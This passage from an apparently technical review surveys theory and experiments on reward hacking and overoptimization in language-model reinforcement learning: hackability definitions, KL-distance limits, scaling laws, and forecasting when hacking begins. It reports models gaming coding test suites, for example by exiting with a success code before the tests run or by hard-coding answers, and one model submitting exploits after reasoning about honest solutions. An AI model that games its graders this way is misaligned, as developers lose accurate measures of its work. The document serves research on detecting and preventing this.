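The three-answer example shows why. Its policies form a triangle whose corners are a model that always fails, one that is always honest and one that always exploits. Average reward is linear in the probabilities, so policies with the same average proxy reward lie on a straight line, as do those with the same average gold reward. If the two lines through a policy cross, they divide its neighbourhood into four wedges, and in one of them the proxy reward is higher and the gold reward lower than at the policy itself.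 Every open set around the policy contains part of that wedge. No such wedge exists only if one of the rewards is constant, or if the lines coincide and both rewards increase on the same side, which makes their rankings identical.

For tasks with many steps, Skalse and colleagues replace the probabilities of answers with visit counts, which record how often a policy takes each action in each state, with later steps weighted less. Average reward is linear in these counts too. They show that an open set of policies is still open when policies are represented by their visit counts, so the same argument works with hyperplanes in place of lines.

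The theorem still applies if we consider only policies that come within a small margin of the best proxy reward, or only policies that are nearly deterministic. The same reasoning covers a limit on KL distance from the starting model. If that model gives every answer some probability, the policies within 0.001 nats of it contain an open set, so any imperfect, non-constant proxy is hackable among them.

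The result is different for finite sets of policies. Skalse and colleagues prove that for any reward function and any finite set with at least two policies that differ in their visit counts, there is another non-constant reward that ranks the policies differently but is unhackable with respect to the first. To find it, they gradually turn the original reward into its negative, along a path that avoids constant rewards. The order of two policies must reverse along the way, and they tie just before it does. At the first tie no comparison has reversed yet, so the two rewards are unhackable. The guarantee is modest because the new reward may differ from the old one only in treating two policies as equal, and the theorem gives no reason to think that a particular reward model is unhackable.

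### What the definition leaves out

In the three-answer example, switching from a model that is always honest to one that always exploits raises the proxy reward from 1 to 2 and lowers the gold reward from 1 to −1, so the pair of rewards is hackable. The gold reward peaks at step 57 with a learning rate of 0.05 and at step 284 with a learning rate of 0.01, but the pair is hackable in both cases. Learning rate, batch size and training length cannot affect whether the pair is hackable, because the definition does not depend on the starting policy, the order in which training visits policies, the step size or the probability of reaching any policy.

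A pair of rewards can be hackable even if training never lowers the gold reward. Suppose the third answer, the exploit, had a gold reward of 1.5 instead of −1. A model that gives this answer 60% of the time and fails otherwise earns a proxy reward of 1.2 and a gold reward of 0.9, while an always-honest model earns 1 under both, so the pair is still hackable. Under the multiplicative update, however, the gold reward changes at a rate equal to the covariance of the two rewards under the current policy. That covariance can't be negative because both rewards now rank the answers in the same order, so the gold reward would rise throughout training and hacking would never begin.

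Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking. They consider their definition arguably too strict, mainly because it treats the proxy and gold rewards symmetrically. It therefore counts complex policies with a low proxy reward and a high gold reward, even though training on the proxy is unlikely to find them. Their example is that an agent learning to wash dishes will probably not solve climate change. They propose that future work weight policies by how likely they are to be encountered during training.

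Skalse and colleagues' theorem doesn't predict when a given run will start hacking its reward because they deliberately left out the training path, as the behaviour of deep reinforcement learning is hard to predict. An unhackable proxy would be safe with any optimizer, learning rate, batch size and length of training. They prove that if policies can vary freely, no imperfect proxy is unhackable unless it is constant and so teaches nothing. Developers therefore can't establish safety by inspecting the rewards alone. They have to limit the policies or the optimization, as Skalse and colleagues also conclude.

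### Restricting the set to what training can reach

An obvious fix is to consider only the policies that training can reach in $T$ updates from the starting model. With exact multiplicative updates, these are the starting policy and the $T$ policies that follow it. The proxy reward rises at every update, so the pair is hackable on this set exactly when the gold reward has fallen at least once. That first happens at $T = 58$ with a learning rate of 0.05 and at $T = 285$ with 0.01. So for a run of 100 updates, the pair is hackable at the higher rate but not at the lower one.

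The definition now identifies when hacking begins, but it cannot predict this. To apply it, a researcher must already know the gold reward after every update, and can read the peak directly from those numbers.

Real updates use sampled answers, which makes the reachable set much larger. Suppose each update uses ten answers from the three-answer model, weighted as in GRPO, and each answer has its own logit. One possible first batch contains six exploits, three honest solutions and one failure. At a learning rate of 0.05, this batch would raise the average proxy reward from 0.10100 to 0.10106 and lower the gold reward from 0.09800 to 0.09796. The definition sets no minimum size for these changes, so the pair is hackable after a single update, even though the chance of drawing this batch from the starting model is less than one in a billion billion.

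The set must therefore exclude policies that training is very unlikely to reach. With such a probability cutoff, whether the reward counts as hackable depends on the batch size as well as on the learning rate and $T$, because a larger batch is less likely to be very unrepresentative. But working out which policies pass the cutoff means predicting how training will go. Nobody can list these policies for a neural network, because each update changes its answers to every prompt at once. Researchers can observe some of them by running the training several times, but this gives experimental evidence rather than a theorem about rewards.

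A set of policies can also be too small. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that its repaired reward is not hackable on a set of just two policies, a reference policy and the policy that is optimal for the repaired reward. Comparing only two endpoints like this can miss the onset of hacking. In the invented run used earlier to compare criteria, the gold reward was 20% at step 0, 40% at step 80 and 27% at step 100. If the set contains only the policies from steps 0 and 100, the rewards are unhackable on it, because both the proxy and gold rewards rose between those steps. Yet by step 100 the gold reward had fallen 13 points from its value at step 80, and more than half of the rollouts were hacks.

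### A stopping rule along a path

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, do track how the policy changes during training. They too describe each policy by its visit counts. In these coordinates, the possible policies form a solid with flat faces, and each reward is a direction. Training that climbs the proxy reward by the steepest route moves in a straight line until it meets a face, then slides along it. If the angle between the proxy and gold directions is less than 90° and training starts inside the solid, the gold reward must rise until training reaches the first face, but it may fall after that.

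Their stopping rule requires an upper limit $\theta$ on that angle. Training should stop as soon as

$$\frac{\text{gain in proxy reward}}{\text{distance moved in visit counts}} < \sin(\theta)\,\lVert R\rVert,$$

where $\lVert R\rVert$ is the length of the proxy's direction vector after projection onto the space of possible policies. The left side shrinks as the path turns away from the proxy direction. With $\theta = 30°$, the rule stops training once the path is more than 60° away from that direction. Beyond this point, at least one gold reward within 30° of the proxy would start to fall.

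Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small simulated environments, including grids of up to 14 by 14 squares and random decision processes with up to 512 states. They knew the gold reward exactly and made proxies by mixing it with a second random reward. The gold reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. The rule prevented every such fall, but stopping early lost 10 to 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment.

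The experiments contain no training steps in the usual sense. Karwowski and colleagues varied the strength of a regularization term, which favours randomness, and solved each problem separately at every strength. Their rule measures progress by distance in visit counts. A developer could in principle check it at each saved version of a model and obtain a step number, but that number would depend on the learning rate, which the rule does not include. Halving the learning rate would roughly halve both the gain and the distance per step, so the rule would stop training at about the same policy after twice as many steps. The rule also finds the earliest point at which some gold reward within the angle could fall, and the actual gold reward may fall much later. For a language model, the distance would have to cover the probabilities of all possible answers, and Karwowski and colleagues warn that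 estimates from rollouts may be noisy and take a lot of computation.

The choice of path makes a large difference in the three-answer example, where the angle between the two rewards is 120°. The steepest path in probabilities moves weight directly from failures to exploits, so the gold reward falls from the first step. Under the multiplicative update, with the same rewards and starting model, the gold reward rises almost fivefold before it peaks. We therefore can't use a theorem about steepest ascent to predict when hacking begins for an optimizer that takes a different path.

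### Weakening the KL penalty

*Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) reduces the problem to a single prompt with a fixed list of answers and finds the policy that maximizes the average proxy reward minus $1/\lambda$ times the KL distance from the starting model. The solution follows exactly the same path as the three-answer example, because it is the formula for the multiplicative update with $\lambda$ in place of the learning rate times the number of steps. As $\lambda$ grows, the penalty weakens and the policy moves further from the start, so the formula traces the whole curve of overoptimization.

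Training for 57 steps at a learning rate of 0.05, or for 284 steps at 0.01, produces nearly the same policy as training to convergence with a penalty weight of about 0.35. In this one idealized case, we can use the cumulative learning rate to convert a theory stated in terms of penalty strength into training steps.

The translation relies on the multiplicative update. With plain gradient updates, the exploit's share of answers in the same example first rises slightly and then falls well below its starting value, which no value of $\lambda$ reproduces. Zhu and colleagues assume that training converges at each penalty strength. The converged policy doesn't depend on the learning rate or batch size, so neither appears in their analysis.

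Their theorem about overoptimization concerns the end of the path, where the penalty has vanished. They trace overoptimization to answers that are rarely compared. Suppose one answer is worth 1 and two others are worth 0, and the data for the reward model compare the good answer with the first bad answer 1,000 times but with the second only once. In their model of human judgement, the second bad answer has a 27% chance of winning that single comparison. If it wins, the standard way of fitting the reward gives it an unboundedly high score, and a policy that maximizes the score chooses it. This explains how a proxy can come to favour a bad answer, but the number of updates needed before the policy chooses that answer depends on the optimizer.

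Zhu and colleagues also trained a 125-million-parameter language model with PPO, using a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard. Overoptimization appeared within a few thousand steps with conventionally trained proxies, but the gold reward kept rising when they trained the proxy with their method. They varied the proxy, so the comparison shows that onset depends on the quality of the reward model, but not how it depends on the learning rate or batch size.

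### High proxy reward at almost no KL distance

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) ask whether limiting KL distance from the starting model can keep training safe. They treat the proxy reward as the gold reward plus an error, and the answer depends on how often very large errors occur. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values shrinks more slowly than any exponential. If the starting model's proxy rewards are heavy-tailed, they prove that some policy has an arbitrarily high average proxy reward at an arbitrarily small KL distance. If the gold reward is light-tailed, such a policy's average gold reward is essentially no higher than the starting model's.

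The policy in the proof makes a few extreme answers slightly more common. For example, if the error exceeds $t$ with probability $1/t^3$, a new policy that raises this probability to $1/t$ adds about 1.5 to the average proxy reward for any large $t$. The KL distance is 0.08 nats for $t = 100$, 0.013 for $t = 1{,}000$ and 0.0017 for $t = 10{,}000$. With a light tail, where the error exceeds $t$ with probability $e^{-t}$, raising the probability to $1/t$ adds about 1 to the average, but the KL distance stays close to 1 nat however large $t$ is.

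This path is measured by KL distance or by the weight of the KL penalty, and neither corresponds to training steps. In the heavy-tailed example, the policies closest to the starting model take longest to find. At 256 rollouts per step, an answer with an error above 100 would appear about once in 3,900 steps, and one with an error above 10,000 about once in 3.9 billion, unless training made such answers more likely in some other way. The theorem proves only that these policies exist. Kwa and colleagues say that the outcome depends on training dynamics, and they think training with a KL penalty is more likely to end at a different policy.

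They found little sign of heavy tails in practice. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each of two open reward models, and also used one of these, Starling 7B-alpha, to score 16,000 sequences written by Llama 7B-chat. The rewards looked light-tailed or, in one case, ambiguous. A search for adversarial inputs also found no way to raise the average reward much with little KL divergence. Using its best result 1% of the time would add 13.35 nats of divergence and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. A bounded reward, such as a pass or fail from a test suite, can't be heavy-tailed, so this theorem does not explain the hacking in the LeetCode runs.

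Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the error and the gold reward are both light-tailed and independent of each other, and the gold reward has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty raises the gold reward without bound. This seems to contradict the overoptimization that Gao and colleagues observed with learned reward models, and Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors there were not independent of the gold reward. They give an example in which the error averages zero at every level of gold reward but is large only for answers with middling gold reward. The highest proxy scores then go to middling answers with large positive errors, so strong selection on the proxy brings the gold reward back to its original average. The point at which the gold reward starts to fall therefore depends on how the errors are distributed, even before considering the learning rate.

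### A lower bound on the gold reward

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines hacking relative to a base policy, such as the model before reinforcement learning. A proxy is a reward that correlates with the gold reward on the base policy's behaviour, and hacking occurs when optimizing the proxy leaves the gold reward lower than it was under the base policy. In the three-answer example at a learning rate of 0.05, hacking by this definition begins at step 88, while the gold reward peaks at step 57.

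They also prove a lower bound. Let $\Delta_{\text{proxy}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{gold}}$ be the changes in the two average rewards since the start, each divided by that reward's standard deviation under the base policy, and let $\rho$ be the correlation. Then

$$\Delta_{\text{gold}} \ge \frac{1}{\rho}\left(\Delta_{\text{proxy}} - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

For a model that gives one answer per prompt, the chi-squared divergence $\chi^2$ is the sum of $\pi(y)^2/\pi_{\text{init}}(y)$ over all answers, minus 1. It grows much faster than KL distance when a rare answer becomes common. Every term on the right-hand side except the correlation can be estimated without the gold reward.

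The correlation in the three-answer example is 0.95, so the bound is easy to calculate along the path of the multiplicative update.

| Learning rate × steps | KL distance (nats) | Chi-squared divergence | Lower bound on gold reward | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 0.47 | 2.3 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| 2.84 | 1.18 | 12.9 | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| 4 | 2.67 | 105 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
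| 4.68 | 3.69 | 252 | −0.04 | −0.04 |

The bound peaks at about 2.9, close to the true peak at 2.84. It is this tight because the two rewards differ on only one answer, which soon accounts for nearly all of the divergence. A real reward model makes errors on many answers, including some whose frequency barely changes, so the bound would usually be looser.

The theorem does not determine when hacking begins, because its bound applies to any policy that avoids answers the base policy never gives, however training arrived at it. Finding the onset requires the sequence of policies during training, which depends on the update rule and the learning rate. Laidlaw and colleagues did not try to find when hacking began in their experiments. They varied the type and strength of the penalty and compared the gold rewards of the trained policies, with five random seeds per setting. In the language-model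 experiment, where a larger reward model served as the gold standard, the median gold reward was 16.37 for the base policy and 9.16 after training without a penalty. It was 16.81 with the best KL penalty and 16.94 with the best chi-squared penalty.

The correlation is hard to measure when the exploit is rare. A sample of 200 answers from the three-answer starting model has an 82% chance of containing no exploit. In that case the measured correlation would be exactly 1, because the two rewards agree on every other answer. The penalty term in the bound would then be zero, and the calculation would wrongly imply that the gold reward keeps rising as long as the proxy does.

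## How well does KL distance locate the peak of true performance?

No theorem about rewards gives the point where the gold reward peaks, so researchers have to measure it in training runs and look for a quantity that has the same value at each peak. Gao and colleagues tried KL distance from the starting model. The peak stayed at nearly the same KL distance when they changed the size of the model being trained or the strength of the KL penalty, but it moved when they changed the reward model. They did not vary the learning rate or the batch size.

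### The formulas and their peaks

The starting models were GPT-3 models fine-tuned on human demonstrations of instruction following. The gold-standard reward model had 6 billion parameters and stood in for human judges, who are expensive. Gao and colleagues used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the answer with the higher gold reward as preferred, and held back 10% of the pairs for testing. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter model against each proxy and tracked the gold reward.

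They optimized with PPO, using no KL penalty in most runs, and with best-of-n sampling. Best-of-n involves no training. It generates $n$ answers from the model and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Its KL distance is $\ln n - (n-1)/n$, or about 6 nats for 1,000 answers and 10 nats for 60,000.

Let $d$ be the square root of the KL distance, and set the gold reward of the starting model to zero. The curves that fitted best were

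$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta\ln d) \qquad\text{and}\qquad R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d).$$

The coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. Roughly, $\alpha$ measures how much the gold reward gains from optimization, and $\beta$ measures how quickly further optimization cancels the gain. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data from up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. They chose the reinforcement-learning formula by trying several forms on the data. This formula can't hold near the start of training because its slope there is infinite.

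The gold reward peaks where the slope is zero. For reinforcement learning, the slope is $\alpha - \beta\ln d - \beta$, so the peak is at

$$d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}, \quad\text{with a gold reward of } \beta e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}.$$

For best-of-n, the slope of the gold reward with respect to $d$ is $\alpha - 2\beta d$, so the peak is at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$, with a gold reward of $\alpha^2/(4\beta)$. If $\alpha$ is 0.6 and $\beta$ is 0.12, for example, the peak is at $d = 2.5$, a KL distance of 6.25 nats, which takes about 1,400 answers per prompt to reach.

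For reinforcement learning, if $\alpha$ is 0.5 and $\beta$ is 0.2, then $d$ at the peak is $e^{1.5}$, or 4.48, which corresponds to a KL distance of 20.1 nats. The exponential makes this distance sensitive to the coefficients, as the invented values below show.

| $\alpha$ | $\beta$ | KL distance at the peak (nats) | Gold reward at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 35.0 | 1.07 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 20.1 | 0.90 |
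| 0.5 | 0.22 | 12.7 | 0.79 |

A 10% change in $\beta$ moves the peak by 7 to 15 nats but changes its height by less than 20%.

The curve is also flat near the top. Whatever the coefficients, the formula gives 95% of the maximum gain at half the peak's KL distance and 92% at twice that distance. A developer choosing when to stop training can therefore misjudge the KL distance by a factor of two and lose little of the gain. But the flatness makes the onset hard to pinpoint. In the middle row of the table, the gold reward is within 1% of its maximum from 15 to 26 nats.

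### Separating KL distance from step count

Without a penalty, KL distance grew roughly with the square of the step count, so $d$ was roughly proportional to the number of steps $t$. Substituting $d = ct$ gives

$$R = ct\,(\alpha - \beta\ln c - \beta\ln t),$$

which has the same form in $t$ as the original has in $d$. Within a single run, the formula therefore fits the step count as well as it fits KL distance. It can fit other measures too. *RePO* (2025), which introduces a method of training directly on preferences, replaces KL distance with the average margin by which the model favours the preferred answer, and the gold reward with win rates judged by GPT-4. The formula still fitted well.

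Only runs that gain KL distance at different speeds can show whether KL distance or step count determines when the peak occurs. In the example with a peak at 20.1 nats, suppose the model reaches 1 nat at step 100. The gold reward then peaks at step 448. Suppose changing the settings halves $c$, so the model takes twice as many steps to reach each KL distance. If KL distance determines the peak, the peak will move to step 896, still at 20.1 nats. If step count determines it, the peak will stay at step 448, where the KL distance is only 5.0 nats.

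Gao and colleagues trained models of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against the same 12-million-parameter proxy. The larger model's KL distance grew less per step, so its gold reward took more steps to peak, but it peaked at almost the same KL distance as the smaller model's. The gap between the proxy and gold rewards was also nearly the same for both models. Results were similar with a 3-billion-parameter proxy. This favours KL distance over step count for locating the peak, although the evidence covers only two model sizes.

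The other comparison varied the KL penalty, with a policy and a proxy of 1.2 billion parameters each. A stronger penalty slowed the growth of KL distance and eventually stopped it. But when Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against KL distance, the runs lay on the same curve. The penalty determined where on the curve a run stopped, so they compare its effect on gold reward to early stopping.

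The three-answer example behaves in exactly this way. Without a penalty, the learning rate times the number of steps, $\eta t$, determines how far the model has moved. Call this quantity $\lambda$. If the trainer subtracts $b$ times the KL distance from the reward, the multiplicative update takes the model through the same series of probabilities, but $\lambda$ grows more slowly:

$$\lambda_{t+1} = (1-\eta b)\,\lambda_t + \eta.$$

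With a penalty of weight $b$, $\lambda$ approaches $1/b$ but never exceeds it. At a learning rate of 0.05 and a penalty weight of 0.2, the gold reward peaks at about step 84, compared with step 57 without the penalty, but the KL distance at the peak is still 1.18 nats. At a weight of 0.5, $\lambda$ never exceeds 2, so the KL distance levels off at 0.47 nats and the gold reward at 0.40. The gold reward never falls in this run, but it ends below the unpenalized run's peak of 0.49.

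In this example, the KL distance determines both the proxy reward and the gold reward. In the real runs, the proxy reward at a given KL distance was higher with a penalty than without one, while the gold reward was the same. The penalty must therefore have changed what the models learned, not only how fast they learned it.

The result may also not generalize well. Gao and colleagues warn that it could be particularly sensitive to the training settings. They also note that PPO itself limits how far the model moves from its recent versions, which appears to cause less overoptimization than an explicit KL penalty, for reasons they do not know. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) states that a higher explicit penalty reduces overoptimization at a given KL distance, though it may take more training steps to reach that distance. If so, runs with different penalties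 would lie on different curves. Gao and colleagues' measurements contradict this, but only for one pair of model and proxy.

### A better proxy moves the peak

The peak shifted when Gao and colleagues changed the size of the proxy. They held the model and the amount of preference data constant, and could use the same $\alpha$ for every proxy in the reinforcement-learning runs, while $\beta$ fell smoothly as the proxy grew. In the formula, a lower $\beta$ with the same $\alpha$ puts the peak at a larger KL distance, as the table shows from the bottom row to the top. A KL limit that suits one reward model may therefore be much too loose or too strict for another.

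More preference data also led to higher gold rewards and less overoptimization, but Gao and colleagues found no equally clean trend in the coefficients. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one from a simplified model. Each possible answer has a gold reward drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and a fraction $p$ of all answers is relevant to any given prompt. A reward model learns from $M$ comparisons between pairs of answers. They prove that no policy within $K$ nats of the starting model can gain more than

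$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}.$$

Intuitively, a budget of $K$ nats can select the best of about $e^K$ answers, and the best of $N$ normal draws is about $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln N}$ above average. $M$ comparisons cover at most $2M$ answers, of which about $2pM$ are relevant to the prompt. The data contain no information about other answers, so searching more answers than that is useless. The KL budget should therefore grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Twice as many comparisons justify another 0.7 nats, and 500 times as many justify another 6.2.

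In experiments by Aouad and colleagues, a 70-billion-parameter "gold" reward model labelled between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They trained proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on these labels, then used them to select among up to 8,192 answers per prompt. For the smallest proxy, the highest gold reward grew almost exactly with $\sqrt{\ln M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons ($R^2$ = 0.992), although $\ln M$ fitted nearly as well (0.990). These fits describe the height of the peak, not the KL distance at which it occurs. The theoretical bound levels off instead of falling, so it limits how much KL distance can be useful but does not locate the point where more becomes harmful. Aouad and colleagues did not train any policies by reinforcement learning and name this as a next step.

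Other researchers have trained models further from their starting point without reward hacking by changing how the reward model scores unfamiliar answers. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, selected the answers that a reward model scored highest, then trained it to lower those scores relative to those of a reference model's answers while still predicting the human preferences in its data. They repeated this until the reward model no longer overrated the selected answers. They then used PPO to train a summarization model against this reward model, with no KL penalty. The summarization model reached a high KL distance, and its summaries were as good as or better than those from several standard methods.

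*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) compares KL penalties of various strengths with a method that keeps the model within the range of answers the reward model was trained on. Runs with KL penalties overoptimized at KL distances that the new method exceeded without overoptimizing. According to the paper, this happens because the region within a given KL distance has a different shape from the region where the reward model is reliable, so a model can leave the reliable region after a short move in one direction or stay inside it over a long move in another.

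### Equal KL distance, different behaviour

KL distance works particularly badly across different optimization methods, and Gao and colleagues conclude that it "should not be used to compare the amount of optimization between different optimization algorithms". In their experiments, the gold reward rose and fell over a much larger KL distance with reinforcement learning than with best-of-n. Best-of-n selects among answers the starting model already gives, so its KL distance grows only with the logarithm of $n$. Reinforcement learning builds each update on the last, and its changes accumulate. The two methods look much more alike when the gold reward is plotted against the proxy reward, although reinforcement learning reaches a higher peak.

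*KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) compares PPO with an algorithm that learns the value of each token, using various penalty strengths and two datasets. Both algorithms had nearly the same reward-model score at a given KL distance. Because the comparison uses reward-model scores, it doesn't show whether a separate gold reward would peak at the same KL distance for both.

For best-of-n and similar sampling methods, *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, the gold reward has at most one turning point as selection strength or KL distance increases. If the gold reward rises and then falls, it does not recover later. The proof relies on the fact that increasing $n$ steadily shifts probability towards answers with higher proxy rewards, which training a neural network is not guaranteed to do.

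A harmless change can also add as much KL distance as an exploit. A model that starts every answer with a phrase the original used one time in five has moved 1.61 nats, as far as in the earlier example where an exploit rose from 1% to 50%, but it may be no worse at the task. Real models do converge on phrases like this. In a story-writing experiment in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) found the same opening line in 94% of a model's stories when its gold rating peaked.

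### Why learning rate and batch size might matter

Gao and colleagues used mostly default PPO settings, and they caution that other settings could produce different trends. If a higher learning rate only made the model follow the same path faster, the peak would stay at the same KL distance, as in the three-answer example. Sampling noise could move the peak, because it adds KL distance without increasing either reward.

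For small changes, KL distance grows with the square of the distance the weights have moved. The KL distance from updates in a consistent direction therefore grows with the square of the number of updates, while the KL distance from noise grows only in proportion to that number because noise partly cancels. Gao and colleagues observed roughly quadratic growth, which suggests that consistent updates produced most of the KL distance in their runs.

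Suppose the gold reward peaks when consistent updates have contributed 10 nats of KL distance and noise has added 2, so the measured distance at the peak is 12 nats. Doubling the learning rate halves the number of updates needed, but each update contributes four times as much noise in KL terms, so noise adds 4 nats and the peak moves to 14. Doubling the batch size at the original learning rate halves the noise contribution to 1 nat, and the peak moves to 11. This calculation assumes plain gradient updates with independent noise. Under these assumptions, KL distance at the peak stays constant only when noise is a small part of the total.

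To test this, an experiment would need to record gold reward and KL distance together while varying one of these settings. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) logs KL distance at several learning rates, but mainly to study an objective that drops the usual KL constraint.

### Training with language-model judges

Raychev and colleagues recorded ratings throughout training in a more recent set-up. Their models wrote two stories for each prompt, and a language-model judge picked the better one. Online direct preference optimization (DPO) then trained the models to make the preferred story more likely relative to the other. The gold standard was a 32-billion-parameter judge trained on Reddit votes. The researchers converted its choices into Elo ratings, which rank players by their wins and losses against one another.

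Models of four sizes were trained against the same kind of 4-billion-parameter judge, which reasoned before giving a verdict. The default learning rate was 10⁻⁶ and the batch size was 64 pairs. The gold rating peaked around step 130 for the 8-billion-parameter model and around step 320 for the 4-billion-parameter model, so step count can't predict the peak across these models. The two smaller models peaked near the end of the roughly 460 recorded steps, so their true peaks may have come later.

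Gao and colleagues found the reverse order, with the larger model taking more steps to peak. If KL distance at the peak were constant here too, the larger models would have to gain KL distance faster. Raychev and colleagues suggest that larger models may find a judge's weaknesses sooner, so they could instead peak at a smaller KL distance. The KL records can't settle this, because the researchers could not establish how all the stored values had been processed.

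Raychev and colleagues also varied the DPO coefficient, which controls how strongly training holds the model near its starting point. Lowering it from 0.1 to 0.002 raised the highest gold rating from 357 to 1,122 and the KL distance recorded at that peak from 0.061 to 0.887 nats. This resembles the early part of the curve in Gao and colleagues' work, where performance improves as the model moves further from its starting point. But smoothing had altered the KL values and even made some negative, which a true KL distance cannot be. Raychev and colleagues decline to infer a safe KL limit from them.

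### A small change can be a complete exploit

The gold peak is a less useful criterion when a model can cheat a test suite with a few lines of code. KL distance does provide a firm minimum in this case. If the starting model hacks in a fraction $p$ of its answers, no model can hack in half of them without moving at least

$$\frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1}{4p(1-p)}$$

nats. This is the distance needed to change only the exploit's probability, and any other change adds to it. The minimum is 0.5 nats for an exploit that starts at 10%, 1.6 nats at 1% and 2.8 nats at 0.1%. Spread over an answer of 1,000 tokens, 2.8 nats is less than 0.003 nats per token. With a 2% threshold for onset, the minimum for the exploit at 0.1% falls to 0.04 nats for the whole answer. A developer can therefore rule out widespread hacking if the KL distance is below the minimum, but a larger distance doesn't show that the model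 is hacking.

The minimum depends on the exploit's starting rate, so KL distance at onset can differ between runs with identical training settings. A different prompt, or training on documents that describe the exploit, can change the starting rate.

Beyond the minimum, KL distance cannot distinguish an exploit from honest work that earns the same reward. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) proves this result for a pass/fail grader and the policy that best trades off reward against a KL penalty. For each prompt, exploits make up the same share of that policy's accepted answers as of the starting model's, however strong the penalty is.

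For example, suppose a model trains on two problems. At first, it solves the easy one honestly half the time and never hacks it. On the hard one, 1% of its answers are honest solutions and 1% are exploits. As the KL penalty weakens, the model approaches a 100% pass rate on both problems. Half of its answers to the hard problem are then exploits, or 25% of its answers overall, and the average KL distance is 2.3 nats. If the hard problem had instead started with 1.9% honest solutions and 0.1% exploits, the KL distance and the proxy reward (the pass rate) would be the same, but only 2.5% of all answers would be exploits, a tenth as many.

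The closest experimental test is *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, published in March 2026 by Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute. They trained four open models of 7 to 120 billion parameters on competitive programming problems with a variant of GRPO. Three exploits let programs pass the tests without solving the problem, for instance by exiting with a success code before the tests had checked anything. In the main experiment, the prompt described the exploits and told the model not to use them. The researchers used KL penalty weights of 0, 0.005 and 0.02, and all four models learned to hack under most of these weights. In further runs with a 32-billion-parameter model, they added a weight of 0.1 and varied the description of the exploits, and the model learned to hack faster when the penalty was lower.

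We would expect this whether the penalty only slows movement along a fixed curve or changes the KL distance at onset. Golechha and colleagues logged KL distance during training, but their report plots hack rates by training step and doesn't give the KL distance at onset. It also shows no peak in true performance to compare. They chose problems so hard that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved only about 5%, which left little room for honest performance to rise before hacking took over.

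One result does suggest that the penalty changed more than the speed. Two runs with a 7-billion-parameter model differed only in the penalty weight, 0 or 0.02, and reached similar hack rates. With the penalty, the model much more often reasoned about solving the problem properly and then submitted an exploit. In a follow-up, UK AISI found that the penalty term at this weight was only about 2 to 3% of the total loss. It also found that the KL divergence in the reasoning was much lower for a model that hacked without mentioning it in its reasoning than for a model rewarded for faithful reasoning. The penalized model may therefore have reached a similar hack rate at a smaller total KL distance, by changing its code while keeping its reasoning close to the original model's. If so, the KL distance at onset depends on the penalty, contrary to the pattern that Gao and colleagues found for the gold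 peak. The logged KL values could show whether this happened.

Golechha and colleagues tried six prompt variants with the penalty fixed at 0.02, and the model learned to hack soonest when the prompt encouraged it. Encouragement probably raised the starting hack rate, which would lower both the minimum KL distance at onset and the number of steps before it.

Penalty weights from different studies are hard to compare because the software may not apply them in the same way. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) reports that some widely used public libraries estimate the gradient of the KL penalty incorrectly. A weight of 0.02 may therefore restrain a model differently in two laboratories, even if their setups otherwise match. Measured KL distance avoids this problem if both laboratories calculate it correctly over complete answers. In coding experiments, however, researchers usually date onset by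 training step. Deng and colleagues also define onset as a step in their experiments, where it shifted as they changed the learning rate, number of rollouts and model size one at a time.

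## Can onset be forecast from the training settings?

Deng and colleagues tried to forecast onset before a run begins, using only its recipe, which is their term for the starting model, the order of the prompts and settings such as the learning rate. Their simulator, SimHack, forecast the median onset for eight held-out recipes with an average error of 11.3%. This is encouraging, but all eight recipes used the same model, problems and loophole, and only one had a different learning rate.

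Deng and colleagues collected 325 GRPO runs under 33 recipes, with more than 75,000 training steps in total. They trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-0.6B with LoRA. The recipes differed in learning rate (1 × 10⁻⁵ to 7 × 10⁻⁵), number of rollouts per prompt (8 to 64), weight of the KL penalty, and the choice and order of the problems. In 305 runs, the loophole was the rigged test function. In the other 20, the prompt asked for minimal code that passed a few visible examples, and the grader accepted any solution that did, so a model could hack by hard-coding the answers. To avoid counting honest mistakes, they labelled such a solution a hack only if it passed every visible example and failed every hidden test.

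### The starting hack rate

The simplest forecast, based only on how often the model hacks before training, is unreliable. In Prime Intellect's story experiment, rarer words took longer to spread, but Deng and colleagues found that a model with a higher starting hack rate can take much longer to reach onset than one with a lower rate.

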